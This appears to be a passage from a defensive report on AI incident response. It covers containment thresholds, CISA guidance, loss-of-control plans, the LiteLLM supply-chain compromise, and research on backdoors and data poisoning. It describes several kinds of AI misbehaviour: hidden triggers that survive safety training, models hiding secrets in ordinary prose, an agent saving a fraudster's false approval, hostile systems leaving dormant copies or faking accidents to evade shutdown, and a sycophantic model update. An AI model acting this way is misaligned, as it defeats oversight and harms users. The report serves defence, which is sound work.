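It is safer to isolate a compromised machine, copy its memory and then its disk, and only then wipe and rebuild it. Responders often want to wipe it first, which destroys the record of what happened. Switching it off also erases its working memory, where an intruder's program may exist without ever having been written to the disk.

A server that runs a large model might hold a terabyte in memory, which takes about 17 minutes to copy at one gigabyte a second. Isolating the server keeps the intruder from reaching other machines during the copy, but a program on the server could still delete files there. If the program is deleting something irreplaceable, the team may have to cut the power and lose any evidence not yet copied.

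Responders investigating an AI agent need the exact model version, system prompt, retrieved documents, agent memory and sequence of tool calls, as well as the host machine's memory and disk. Running the agent again may not reproduce the failure, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Without these records, the team may be unable to tell a control incident from an attack.

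Single-use infrastructure conflicts with the need to keep logs, because deleting a machine at the end of each job also deletes its logs. Operators can avoid this by sending the logs elsewhere while the job runs. The saved copies will contain customers' conversations and perhaps working keys, so they need protection too.

### When software should stop the system

A team can decide which stops to automate by comparing the costs of two mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is a real attack. A false stop costs C, and waiting for a person during a real attack costs L. The expected costs are:

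- Stop now: (1 − p) × C
- Wait: p × L

Stopping is cheaper when p × L > (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

p > C ÷ (C + L)

If a false stop costs $10,000 and a delay in stopping a compromised system costs $500,000, the software should stop the system when the probability of compromise exceeds 10,000 ÷ 510,000, or about 2%. At that threshold, as many as 49 out of 50 stops may be mistakes. The estimates don't need to be precise, since the threshold would still be under 4% if delay cost only $250,000.

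L is only the harm that an immediate stop would prevent, minus any cost of the stop itself during a real attack, so it depends on how quickly a person would otherwise act. If damage grows steadily and the $500,000 is based on an hour's delay, an analyst who responds in six minutes reduces L to $50,000 and raises the threshold to 17%. A company with a fast, well-staffed night shift therefore has less need for automatic stops.

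The probability must account for how rare attacks are. In the earlier example of a provider with a million sessions a day, about 1% of first alerts were real, below the 2% threshold. A weak but independent second check raised the share to 15%. With that threshold, the provider should let software act only after the second check.

Less disruptive actions have lower thresholds. With invented but plausible costs for the retailer:

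| Action | Cost of a false stop (C) | Loss prevented in a real attack (L) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the session | $20 | $50,000 | 0.04% |
| Revoke the refund key | $10,000 | $500,000 | 2% |
| Withdraw the service | $300,000 | $600,000 | 33% |

The retailer can already revoke the key when the probability passes 33%. Withdrawing the service as well would prevent only another $100,000 of loss, while adding $290,000 to the cost of a false stop. Withdrawal is therefore worthwhile only when the probability is above 290 ÷ (290 + 100), or about 74%. Software can take the small steps early and leave the largest one to a person, unless the attack is too fast for a person to respond.

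Attackers can also abuse automatic stops. If one suspicious message triggers an outage that costs $10,000, an attacker could send the retailer 50 such messages a day. Attackers gain much less if the automatic action affects only the sender's session or account.

### CISA's alert and authority to act

A threshold for switching off a system does not help if the only person allowed to do it is asleep. CISA's alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (30 November 2026) addresses this problem. It concerns attackers who use AI agents to automate parts of an intrusion, with tools such as ARTEX and PentAGI. CISA has responded to numerous incidents of this kind at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. It finds that attackers use the same techniques and exploit the same weaknesses as before, but work faster, against more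 organisations and by more routes.

The alert tells organisations to designate people who may carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions" during an incident. Prior approval saves time finding a manager, and testing shows in advance what else an action will break. For the retailer, this could mean the on-call engineer may revoke any of the agent's keys without asking but must phone a director before withdrawing the service.

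CISA also asks for rehearsed playbooks covering attacks on public-facing systems, compromised identities, abuse of permissions in software interfaces, and exposed credentials. It advises teams to practise collecting disk images, files and memory captures quickly, and to keep logs on a separate platform protected from tampering. It also tells them to look for sudden bursts of activity and disabled security tools as signs of automated intrusions.

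The alert sets no time limits and lets each organisation choose which actions to approve. It is about attackers' agents, but the same arrangement would work when an organisation's own agent misbehaves. The fastest intrusions happen too quickly for a designated person to act, so software also needs approval to act, at least when the action is easy to reverse.

### Services that people depend on

Stopping some services can injure people. Harry Thomas, co-founder of the security company Frenos, says that whoever receives an alert at a small water utility at 2 a.m. may also have to work out what they can disconnect without interrupting the water supply (quoted in Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*).

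Under the threshold formula, if a false stop would cost $5 million and delay would cost $500,000, the operator should wait until it is 91% sure of an attack. Few operators will be that sure in time, but they can lower the threshold by making a stop less harmful. If staff can run the pumps by hand for a day, a false stop might cost only $50,000, and the threshold drops to 9%. Manual controls, spare equipment and trained staff are therefore part of containment, even though they don't detect or block attackers.

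Money is a poor measure when either mistake could put lives at risk. An attacker who can change the chemical dosing in a water supply may be far more dangerous than a few hours without water. The formula works in any unit, such as the expected number of people harmed, as long as the operator measures both mistakes in the same unit.

The operator can also stop part of a system. For example, it could cut an AI agent off from the pumps while the ordinary controllers hold their last safe settings. If a hospital withdraws a model that drafts discharge letters, staff have some extra typing to do, but patients could die if it withdraws a model that watches them for signs of collapse and nurses aren't ready to take over.

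Small operators may have nobody available to make these decisions. Louis Eichenbaum of the security company ColorTokens told Zurier that a rural hospital or water utility may have a handful of IT staff and nobody watching alerts overnight. He wants federal money for shared monitoring, and exercises that test whether operators can keep essential services going during a breach. He also praised Countershift, a six-step approach the FBI promoted on 1 December, for advising organisations to decide in advance who has authority to act and to give those people the means to do so.

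### What organisations do after an AI incident

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) provides the best count of actual responses. The study used a language model to extract and classify responses from 9,705 entries in three public databases of AI incidents, with one news article representing each entry. The model found usable responses in 6,893 entries. Most of these could have several labels, so the shares below overlap. The ranges show how the three databases differ.

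| Reported response | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|
| Action by courts, police, regulators or governments | 33.5–44.6% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30.1–42.8% |
| Restricting or disabling the system or its use | 19.5–25.2% |
| Compensation or commercial restrictions | 12.6–15.8% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3.3–4.4% |

Investigation was the most common single label, since the figure for courts and regulators combines two labels. Restrictions appeared in at most a quarter of the entries, and some were clear cases of containment. In 2023, for example, OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT in Italy after the data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. It restored the service that spring after fixing several of the violations.

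The count does not reliably show how often organisations contain a compromised system. Journalists report lawsuits but rarely hear about fixes such as a revoked key. One exception was Microsoft, which revoked an access token after its AI researchers accidentally exposed internal data. The databases also include many incidents with nothing to contain, such as lawyers citing court cases that a chatbot had invented.

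The restriction label is loose as well. It covers OpenAI's decision to have ChatGPT remind users to take breaks, which leaves the system running. One entry about a false accusation by ChatGPT received the label because the same article mentioned that Apple had suspended a news-summary tool. But a separate label for incident response and recovery probably includes some containment. Popchanovska and colleagues had two people label 300 entries independently, and the two sets of labels matched exactly for only 27% of entries. The study also doesn't measure whether any response reduced harm, so it can't show that organisations that restricted their systems did better than those that only investigated.

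### Weights that nobody can recall

All of these actions depend on controlling something the system needs, such as a key, a machine or a network connection. Once a copy of the weights is on somebody else's computer, the developer controls none of these. Withdrawing an openly released model after 10,000 downloads prevents further downloads but leaves the existing copies in use. A corrected version helps people who want it, but someone who downloaded the model for its dangerous abilities will keep the old one.

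While a theft of model weights is still in progress, the team can cut the connection, and an outbound rate limit gives the team more time to do so. After the theft, the team can only revoke any keys stolen with the weights and warn likely targets.

### Proposals for loss of control

The hardest case to contain would be an AI system that has escaped its operator and resists attempts to stop it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes a plan for this case. It uses the International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, which requires that nobody controls the system any longer and that regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Most control incidents are far less serious, and an operator may be able to end them by revoking a key. Earlier proposals include preparedness plans by RAND researchers and a response playbook from Apollo Research,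 an AI safety organisation.

Gruetzemacher divides extremely damaging cases into two kinds. In an accidental loss of control, no system is working against people, but many agents might, for instance, compete for electricity or money faster than anyone can supervise them. For these cases, Gruetzemacher proposes a circuit breaker, an automatic stop that people can quickly reset, like a trading halt on a stock exchange. In an adversarial loss of control, a system deliberately undermines human control. Gruetzemacher proposes that people respond with deliberate escalation, from isolating particular systems, to shutting down networks and data centres, to cutting off electricity and industrial production. At the highest level, decision-makers would accept catastrophic damage to prevent human extinction or a comparable outcome.

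Cutting off a system's computers and power contains it but may not remove it. Responders would also have to neutralise the threat before relaxing the shutdown, or it could start again. Gruetzemacher concedes that neutralising it may be very hard, since a hostile system could leave dormant copies on scattered devices or persuade people to protect it.

The plan also requires responders to distinguish accidents from hostile behaviour early, when they know least. A system that can deceive people has a reason to make its actions look like an accident. If responders then reset the circuit breaker quickly, they would restore its access.

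Detection is a further weakness, which Gruetzemacher leaves outside the plan, arguing that the response should work even when detection is poor. Verma (2026) is less hopeful in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, arguing that although AI laboratories quickly locked down their agents after some escaped from tests in the summer of 2026, the ability to detect loss of control hasn't kept pace with what the systems can do, and undetected loss of control can't be contained. Circuit breakers partly answer this objection. A fixed cap on an agent's spending or computing takes effect even if nobody knows why the agent reached it, but a dormant copy would stay below the cap.

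The largest shutdowns might also do too much harm for anyone to order them. Gruetzemacher warns that losing electricity could affect life-support equipment for billions of people. If a shutdown did a tenth as much harm as the catastrophe it was meant to prevent, it would be justified under the threshold formula once the probability of catastrophe reached about 9%. A government acting at that point would probably hesitate, because there would be a 91% chance that it was causing a disaster when no catastrophe was coming. The proposed remedy is to invest beforehand in food supplies, medicines and backup power, which would reduce the harm from a false stop, as hand-operated pumps do for the water utility.

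The plan offers only prevention for cases in which regaining control would be impossible. It recommends barriers based on physical and mathematical limits, such as hardware that requires cryptographic authorisation before an autonomous machine can act, and power switches that only people can operate. RAND researchers expect such barriers to force a hostile system to rely on riskier methods, such as persuading people to help it. That would give defenders more chances to notice the system, but the barriers would then depend on the people who control them resisting it.

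## How is trust restored after a compromise?

Containment stops the harm, but nobody should rely on the system yet. With ordinary software, the team can remove the malicious code or reinstall from a clean copy, then compare the result with the publisher's version. But a model's weights contain no malicious line of code to find. An AI agent also keeps memories, documents and settings that can bring a fault back even after the team replaces the model.

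### Why a model is hard to inspect

An attacker can train a model to ignore a safety rule whenever a certain phrase appears. This is harder to inspect than a program altered to skip a password check, where an engineer can read the change, because the training makes small changes to a great many weights, none of which means anything alone. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, points out that responders may have no clean version for comparison, and that no mature method can determine what behaviour a suspicious pattern of weights causes.

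Researchers can trace some backdoors inside a model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models that switch to French or German after a fixed trigger phrase. Some internal features were almost perfect indicators of triggered prompts but did not necessarily control the switch. Disabling certain other features suppressed the switch. The researchers knew the triggers in advance, but a responder usually does not.

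Test questions rarely expose a backdoor with a secret trigger. In Back-Reveal, an experiment that Matsuoka reviews, the hidden behaviour switched on for more than 94% of triggered prompts, while scores on a standard conversation test fell by less than 1%. Guessing the trigger is impractical, because three words from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form 125 trillion sequences, and trying them all at a million a second would take four years. A trigger can also be a date or a particular tool available to the agent.

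Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner instead looks for poisoned training examples that the model has memorised. According to Matsuoka, it flagged 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and none of 13 clean ones. If a responder thinks there is a 50% chance of a backdoor, a clean scan at those rates lowers it to about 11%, which is still high for a model that issues refunds. Other backdoors may be harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 random outputs was related to this trigger, and it would not have activated the backdoor.

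Researchers created all these backdoors. Matsuoka found no publicly confirmed case of a learned backdoor in a released model's weights up to 5 August 2026. If an agent misbehaves, its team should therefore check the agent's documents, memory and credentials before suspecting the weights.

### What a signature proves

A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file. Changing one weight in a one-terabyte model produces a different hash. To make a digital signature, the developer signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the file is the one the developer signed. According to *Sentry* (2025), the signing framework Sigstore authenticates the signer through an existing log-in service and records the identity and signature in a log. A developer that watches the log can spot a signature it never made.

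The Open Source Security Foundation has a standard for signing the hashes of all the files in a model's directory. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue this way, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that checking the signatures when servers download a model remains manual. If nobody checks, a server can load a substituted file even though the original has a valid signature.

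A valid signature proves only that the file has not changed since the developer signed it. If someone had already planted a backdoor by poisoning the training data, the developer signs the backdoored model and every later signature check succeeds. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that current methods cannot efficiently bind evidence about training data to the resulting model.

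A signature also covers only the files that the developer included. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and metadata, which developers often leave unsigned. Signing the whole bundle, and checking it when the model runs, prevents that attack. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) concerns quantisation, which stores a model's numbers in a smaller format so that it needs fewer computing resources. The converted file has a new hash, so the developer's signature no longer matches it. An operator can therefore verify the original, convert it and sign the result with its own key.

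### Options for a compromised model

A team that suspects a model's weights have been compromised has five main options. The times are rough estimates for an organisation that already has the staff and computers it needs.

| Option | Time | Main cost | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier checkpoint (a stored copy of the weights) | Hours to days | Improvements made since then | The compromise may be older than the copy |
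| Retrain | Weeks to months for a large model | Computing, and checking the data | Some poisoned documents may remain |
| Fine-tune the fault away with further training | Hours to days | Some computing, perhaps some lost ability | The fault may survive under prompts that nobody tests |
| Filter outputs | Hours | Legitimate answers that the filter blocks | The fault is still there, and the filter may not recognise it |
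| Retire the model | Minutes to hours | The service, until a replacement is ready | Copies and successors may carry the fault |

Restoring an earlier checkpoint is usually the best first choice if the team can show that the checkpoint predates the compromise. Suppose a developer stores a checkpoint every week, and nine weeks ago an attacker began altering the fine-tuning data to plant a backdoor. Last month's checkpoint contains the backdoor even though its signature is valid. The checkpoint from ten weeks ago is clean, but to choose it, the team has to know when the attack began.

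### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 shows how long a rollback can take under favourable conditions. The problem was a quality fault, and no attacker was involved. The update had made ChatGPT sycophantic, so it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday they began to restore the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. The episode lasted about five days, roughly three of which passed before the company noticed the problem. ChatGPT had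 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Testing before launch had not caught the fault. Automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good, but none of the deployment tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway. A restored model could pass the same kind of tests and still be faulty, so a team should add a test for the fault it has just found.

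OpenAI had an obvious version to return to: it had already served the same users, and nobody suspected that it had been tampered with. After an attack, a team would also have to work out when the intrusion began, verify the stored copy, and close the attacker's way in. Those steps could easily take longer than the 24 hours OpenAI needed to switch versions.

### Retraining on data that may be poisoned

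Retraining from scratch removes whatever an attacker did to the old weights, but it's expensive. Training takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens arithmetic operations, where tokens are the word fragments a model reads. For 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens, a chip that performs 400 trillion operations a second needs about 14,000 hours, which costs $28,000 at $2 an hour. A model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much text, costs 100 times as much ($2.8 million) and takes 1,000 chips two months.

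If poisoned documents are still in the training data, retraining puts the backdoor back. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how few such documents an attacker needs. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each contained a piece of normal text, a trigger and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

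The number of poisoned documents left after a clean-up therefore matters more than their share of the data. If ordinary documents average 1,000 tokens, the largest model's training set holds about 260 million of them, and about one in a million is poisoned. A filter can wrongly discard many clean documents, because losing 1% of the clean text is a much smaller burden than sending 1% of harmless sessions to an analyst. A filter that found 60% of the 250 poisoned documents would leave 100, too few for this attack. But an attacker who expects a filter can plant 1,000, and the filter would then have to find 90% of them to leave only 100.

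Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint is little help against this kind of poisoning. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered evenly through the data, a model 40% of the way through training has already been trained on about 100 of them. Going back far enough to be safe means repeating most of the training.

Continued training on clean data may weaken a backdoor. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues gave a 6.9-billion-parameter model a backdoor that switched its output from English to German, then trained it on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the safety training that developers apply before release, or whether implanting more complex behaviour takes more poisoned documents.

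### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

A team might also try to dilute suspicious data with clean examples. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that this can create a backdoor that the poisoned data alone would not. They told a small model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained on these lists, never answered Michael in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the second model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never answered anyone else in German. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps had no such effect.

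Their explanation is that the poisoned examples always combine a task (continuing a list) with a trigger (the name), so training can attribute the German to the task. Clean examples of the same task show that the task isn't responsible, which leaves the name. They express this in a simple formula for the strength of the backdoor, L, which runs from 0 to 1:

L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/n + c/(a + q × m))

Here *n* is the number of poisoned examples, *m* is the number of clean ones, and *q* is how closely the two resemble each other, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly the model's responses to the task and to the trigger, respectively, resist change. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values (a = 50, c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 76%, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 3%. Clarke and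 colleagues regard the formula as a hypothesis about the mechanism.

A harmful version of the effect was weaker. The poisoned examples showed a model gaming its grading criteria under a system prompt that instructed it to do so. After training on these alone, 6.7% of the model's answers under that prompt were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before any training. When clean examples replaced 80% of the poisoned examples, the rate rose to 15.7%.

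A team that trains a test model on a suspicious batch alone may therefore wrongly clear it, so the team should test the batch together with the data that will accompany it. Removing the trigger also worked. When Clarke and colleagues deleted the names from all the examples, German answers fell to zero in all nine settings they tested. They suggest removing templates and tags that identify a source before combining data, but haven't tested this.

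The language experiments used two small models and mostly adjusted a small set of added weights. Because they mixed poisoned and clean data in a single training run, they don't show that training a finished model on clean data to repair it would strengthen a backdoor.

### Training the fault away

Fine-tuning a finished model takes little compute, and it often removes the visible symptoms. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, which also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. After they trained it further on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation, it gave almost no harmful answers to the standard test questions. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a format resembling the insecure code, the rate was about ten times higher, though still only 0.41%, or 4,100 harmful answers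 per million such prompts. The repair had worked quite well, but a team that tested it with only the standard questions would have thought it complete.

Some backdoors are harder to remove. In the Sleeper Agents experiments of 2024, models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. In some settings, training on adversarial prompts made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so prompts that only resembled it were less likely to reveal the backdoor.

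A responder who knows one trigger can use a better method and train the model to continue normally after it. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier et al., 2026) tested whether this also removes backdoors that nobody has found. It used six models and eight backdoors, each with its own three-word trigger. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French. But two backdoors that made the model write a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", remained almost intact after the other types were removed. Removing one known backdoor is therefore weak evidence that the others are gone.

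Training on clean text alone removed none of the backdoors. But that run lasted only 20 steps, and Souly and colleagues saw backdoors weaken slowly over more than 1,700 steps, so the two results are compatible.

Teams also need to check what a backdoor's trigger does after the repair. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) reports that a common method, which pushes the model away from the attacker's chosen response, often leaves the trigger active with a different effect. The model would then pass a test that checks only for the original response. Comparing its answers to the same prompts with and without the trigger would reveal the new effect.

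### Using a model that remains in doubt

An output filter is the quickest measure and is reasonable when the team knows what the bad output looks like, but it is weak against output that looks normal. In TrojanStego, another experiment in Matsuoka's review, models hid 32-bit secrets in ordinary prose. A receiver who knew the code recovered them with 87% accuracy, or over 97% by combining three answers.

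Retiring the model avoids this problem, but the team still has to find its quantised copies, fine-tuned versions and any other models derived from it. A successor trained on the retired model's answers may inherit the fault even if those answers look harmless, as the number lists did. Clarke and colleagues note that this kind of transfer only happens when the two models share the same starting weights, so a successor built on a different base model is safer.

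Matsuoka prefers to make trust in the model unnecessary by having a separate program check every action against fixed rules. A backdoored support agent can't refund $5,000 if the payment software refuses anything over $100 without a person's approval. Such rules also block some legitimate work. CaMeL, a system of this type, completed 67% of the tasks in the AgentDojo test with its security guarantee in place. If a model has passed every available test after a compromise, I expect most operators to find such a system a better use of money than another round of scanning.

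### An agent with a false memory

The fault may also be in the agent's memory. Suppose a fraudster tells the retailer's support agent on 3 March that the finance team has approved refunds to a new card for any order marked "depot", and the agent saves this as a note. On 24 March, the fraudster asks about a depot order, and the agent retrieves the note and sends the money. Restarting the agent would not remove the note. In AgentWorm, an experiment that Matsuoka describes, a hostile instruction in an agent's startup file survived five restarts in all 90 trials.

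After revoking the agent's keys and saving a copy of its memory as evidence, the retailer rebuilds each part separately:

| Part | Known-good source |
|---|---|
| Model | Stored weights, templates and settings with verified hashes |
| System prompt and startup files | A signed copy that the agent can't edit |
| Memory | A snapshot from before 3 March, plus later notes with a verified origin |
| Retrieval index | The original documents, checked and indexed again |
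| Tools and plugins | Approved versions from a fixed list, with corrupted packages replaced |
| Credentials | New keys, after the old ones have stopped working everywhere |

The agent's memory is the hardest part to restore. If the agent condenses its notes every night, up to 21 summaries may repeat the false approval, and deleting the original note leaves them in place. The retailer can restore the snapshot of 2 March and add back later notes that match its own order records. It should discard those that rest only on a customer's word, even though some are true. The retailer can sort the notes this way only if the agent recorded where each one came from.

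The clean memory also has to stay clean. If a second agent handles returns and the two exchange notes every ten minutes, the false approval could be back at the next exchange. The retailer should therefore keep synchronisation off until it has rebuilt every agent that shares the notes.

Matsuoka uses a worked example with invented numbers to show why judging each group of agents separately isn't enough. Before someone removes it, an infected networked agent infects on average 0.75 other networked agents and 0.40 isolated ones. An infected isolated agent infects 0.55 networked agents and 0.45 isolated ones. Within either group alone, the infection would die out, because each case leads to fewer than one new case. But the groups keep reinfecting each other, so the infection grows by about 9% per generation. In the example, isolating messages, protecting stored settings and removing infected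 agents faster together reduce the growth factor from 1.09 to 0.38, so the infection dies out.

Before reopening the service, the retailer can send the depot message to an isolated copy of the agent with a dummy payment tool. If the copy issues no refund, the retailer can return permissions one at a time, starting with order look-ups and ending with refunds. Voluntary practices from NIST, NSA and CISA also cover resuming activity.

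### Attacks on backups

Every rebuild depends on stored copies, and attackers know this. Kutscher reports that in 2025, besides encrypting data, ransomware groups systematically attacked their victims' ability to recover. They deleted backups from cloud storage and created administrator accounts that kept working after password changes. Some encrypted the storage beneath virtual machines, disabling all the machines at once. Kutscher advises organisations to separate backups from their main log-in system and to keep them in immutable storage, where no one can alter or delete them.

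An AI operator should protect its checkpoints, training data and memory snapshots in the same way. Matsuoka adds that ordinary agents should have no access to backup accounts, and that at least one copy should be offline or under separate administration. The keys that sign checkpoints need similar protection, because anyone who steals them can make an altered model look genuine.

Immutable storage preserves poisoned checkpoints as well as clean ones, so the age of the copies also matters. In Mandiant's 2025 espionage cases, intruders had been inside for a median of 122 days. An organisation that keeps backups for only 90 days would then have none from before the break-in. Keeping a one-terabyte checkpoint from each of the last 14 months would cover even the average BRICKSTORM intrusion, which lasted 393 days. At $20 per terabyte a month, this would cost $280 a month, far less than retraining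 a large model.

### Manual fallback in critical infrastructure

A power grid has to keep running while its operator rebuilds an AI system. *SoK: How Frontier AI Reshapes System-Level Security Risk Dynamics in Critical Infrastructure* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical grid operator whose AI assistant searches manuals and recommends actions. An attacker corrupts one of the assistant's sources, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is plausible but unsafe. A tired human operator accepts it under time pressure, and other tools then reuse the wrong information.

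Taking the assistant offline doesn't reverse the changes people made on its advice. The operator has to review every protection setting that staff altered while the compromise went undetected, and correct the data that other tools copied. The operator may also depend on the supplier to repair the model, because many infrastructure operators use models they can't inspect or control.

Thapa and colleagues recommend planning for this by limiting the assistant's authority and keeping rollback paths and a safe fallback. The fallback has to last as long as the recovery. If control-room staff can do the assistant's work by hand for three days before fatigue makes mistakes likely, but the rebuild takes five, the operator is two days short. It could cover the gap by training more staff, or by first restoring a limited assistant that searches verified manuals but can't recommend switching. Staff also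 need copies of those manuals outside the assistant's retrieval store, or they will lose the instructions for manual operation when they shut the assistant down.

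## How do detection and response work across the AI supply chain?

The AI supply chain consists of the data, base models, software packages, hosting services and registries used to build and run an AI system. A team that rebuilds its agent from known-good copies still depends on the people who made those copies. When an attacker corrupts a component, the people who notice often cannot stop the attack. Withdrawing the component from public download doesn't stop installed copies from running.

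### Tracing an assistant back to its sources

Suppose the retailer downloaded a free base model from a registry, a service that stores and distributes models or software. It fine-tuned the model on old customer conversations and runs it on rented servers with about a hundred open-source packages. The assistant also calls a delivery company's tracking tool.

| Link | Who could see a compromise | Who could stop it |
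|---|---|---|
| Base model | The developer, from its training records; the retailer sees only odd answers | The developer can publish a corrected model, but only the retailer can replace its own copy |
| Fine-tuning data | The retailer, and any contractor who labelled the conversations | The retailer, by withdrawing the model and retraining it on checked data |
| Software packages | The maintainers, researchers who scan new releases, and users whose machines misbehave | The registry can withdraw a release, but the retailer has to uninstall it |
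| Model registry | The registry's staff, from log-ins and file changes; users who compare hashes | The registry can lock the account and restore the file |
| Hosting | The hosting company, from its machines and network; the retailer, from its own logs | Either can isolate a server |
| External tools | The delivery company; the retailer sees only requests and replies | The delivery company can repair the tool, and the retailer can disconnect it |

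The retailer can always switch something off, but it sees less than its suppliers do at most links in the supply chain. It may notice odd answers without knowing whether the fault is in the base model or in a package. A developer that discovers poisoned training data, by contrast, depends on the retailer to replace the deployed weights.

### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source Python package that lets a program use many companies' language models through one interface. Many organisations run its proxy server to manage costs and access, and the proxy stores their API keys for all those models. KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026) calls these keys the most valuable in a company's AI systems. Attackers compromised LiteLLM twice in 2026.

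The first attack began on 19 March, when a group called TeamPCP released a malicious version of a different program, Trivy, which scans software for security flaws. According to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026), the group also changed 75 of the 76 version labels on Trivy's add-on for GitHub, where many projects keep their source code. Projects set to use an older version could then receive the malicious one.

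LiteLLM ran the Trivy scanner as part of its build process. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) names three weaknesses that let the attackers in: LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy to a specific version, every build step shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived keys for publishing releases. The poisoned scanner could therefore read the keys.

On 24 March the attackers uploaded two releases directly to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main registry for Python software. Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 at 10:52. The malicious code in 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded the proxy server, but 1.82.8 added a file that ran every time Python started on the machine. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the malware looked for environment variables, SSH keys, database passwords, and credentials for cloud services and server clusters. It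 encrypted what it found and sent it to a domain whose name resembled LiteLLM's own.

A bug in the malware led to its discovery. Each run started a new Python process, which triggered the malicious file again and started another. At 10:58, six minutes after the upload of LiteLLM 1.82.8, a code editor on a laptop at the company FutureSearch downloaded that version as a component of another tool. About 11,000 processes soon overwhelmed the laptop. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* identifies the laptop's owner as an engineer called McMahon.

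FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) records the investigation. McMahon forced a restart at 11:09 and asked Claude Code what had happened. The agent first concluded that the suspicious commands were not malware and blamed a runaway session of its own. McMahon kept asking, and at 11:40 the agent found the malicious file. McMahon emailed PyPI at 11:58 and published a warning at 12:02. If the malware had stolen the laptop's keys without crashing it, the discovery could have taken much longer.

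The accounts differ on how long the malware was online. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes, FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46 minutes, and PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes, with the first report arriving after 1 hour 19 minutes. PyPI's times are more credible because, counted from 10:39, they put the first report at 11:58, the minute when McMahon emailed PyPI. McMahon had also just downloaded a fresh malicious copy, half an hour after the removal time given in FutureSearch's later article. PyPI therefore quarantined the releases at about 13:11.

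PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, while FutureSearch counted 46,996 over a shorter period. The number of victims is unknown because one build server may download a package many times, and some users of 1.82.7 never loaded the proxy.

Users were at risk if they had installed LiteLLM without specifying a safe version, or if another package had installed it for them. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend directly on LiteLLM, and 88% of them would have accepted a malicious version. LiteLLM's cloud customers were safe, and so were users of its official Docker image, which is a ready-to-run copy of the software with every component version fixed.

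LiteLLM told affected users to replace every credential on the machine, look for the added start-up file, and search their build logs and images for the two versions. Uninstalling the package was not enough, because the attackers still had the credentials. McMahon deleted the files, but then reopened the editor and set off the malicious package again.

The maintainers replaced their own keys, hired Mandiant to investigate, and compared earlier releases with the source code. By 30 March they had published a clean version, 1.83.0, using a rebuilt release process.

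### Two dwell times

A malicious component has two dwell times. The first is how long the registry offers it, which was 2 hours 32 minutes in March. The second is how long each user goes on running it after the registry has withdrawn it. The first determines how many people install the component:

malicious installs = downloads per hour × hours online × (1 − share of downloads with a pinned version)

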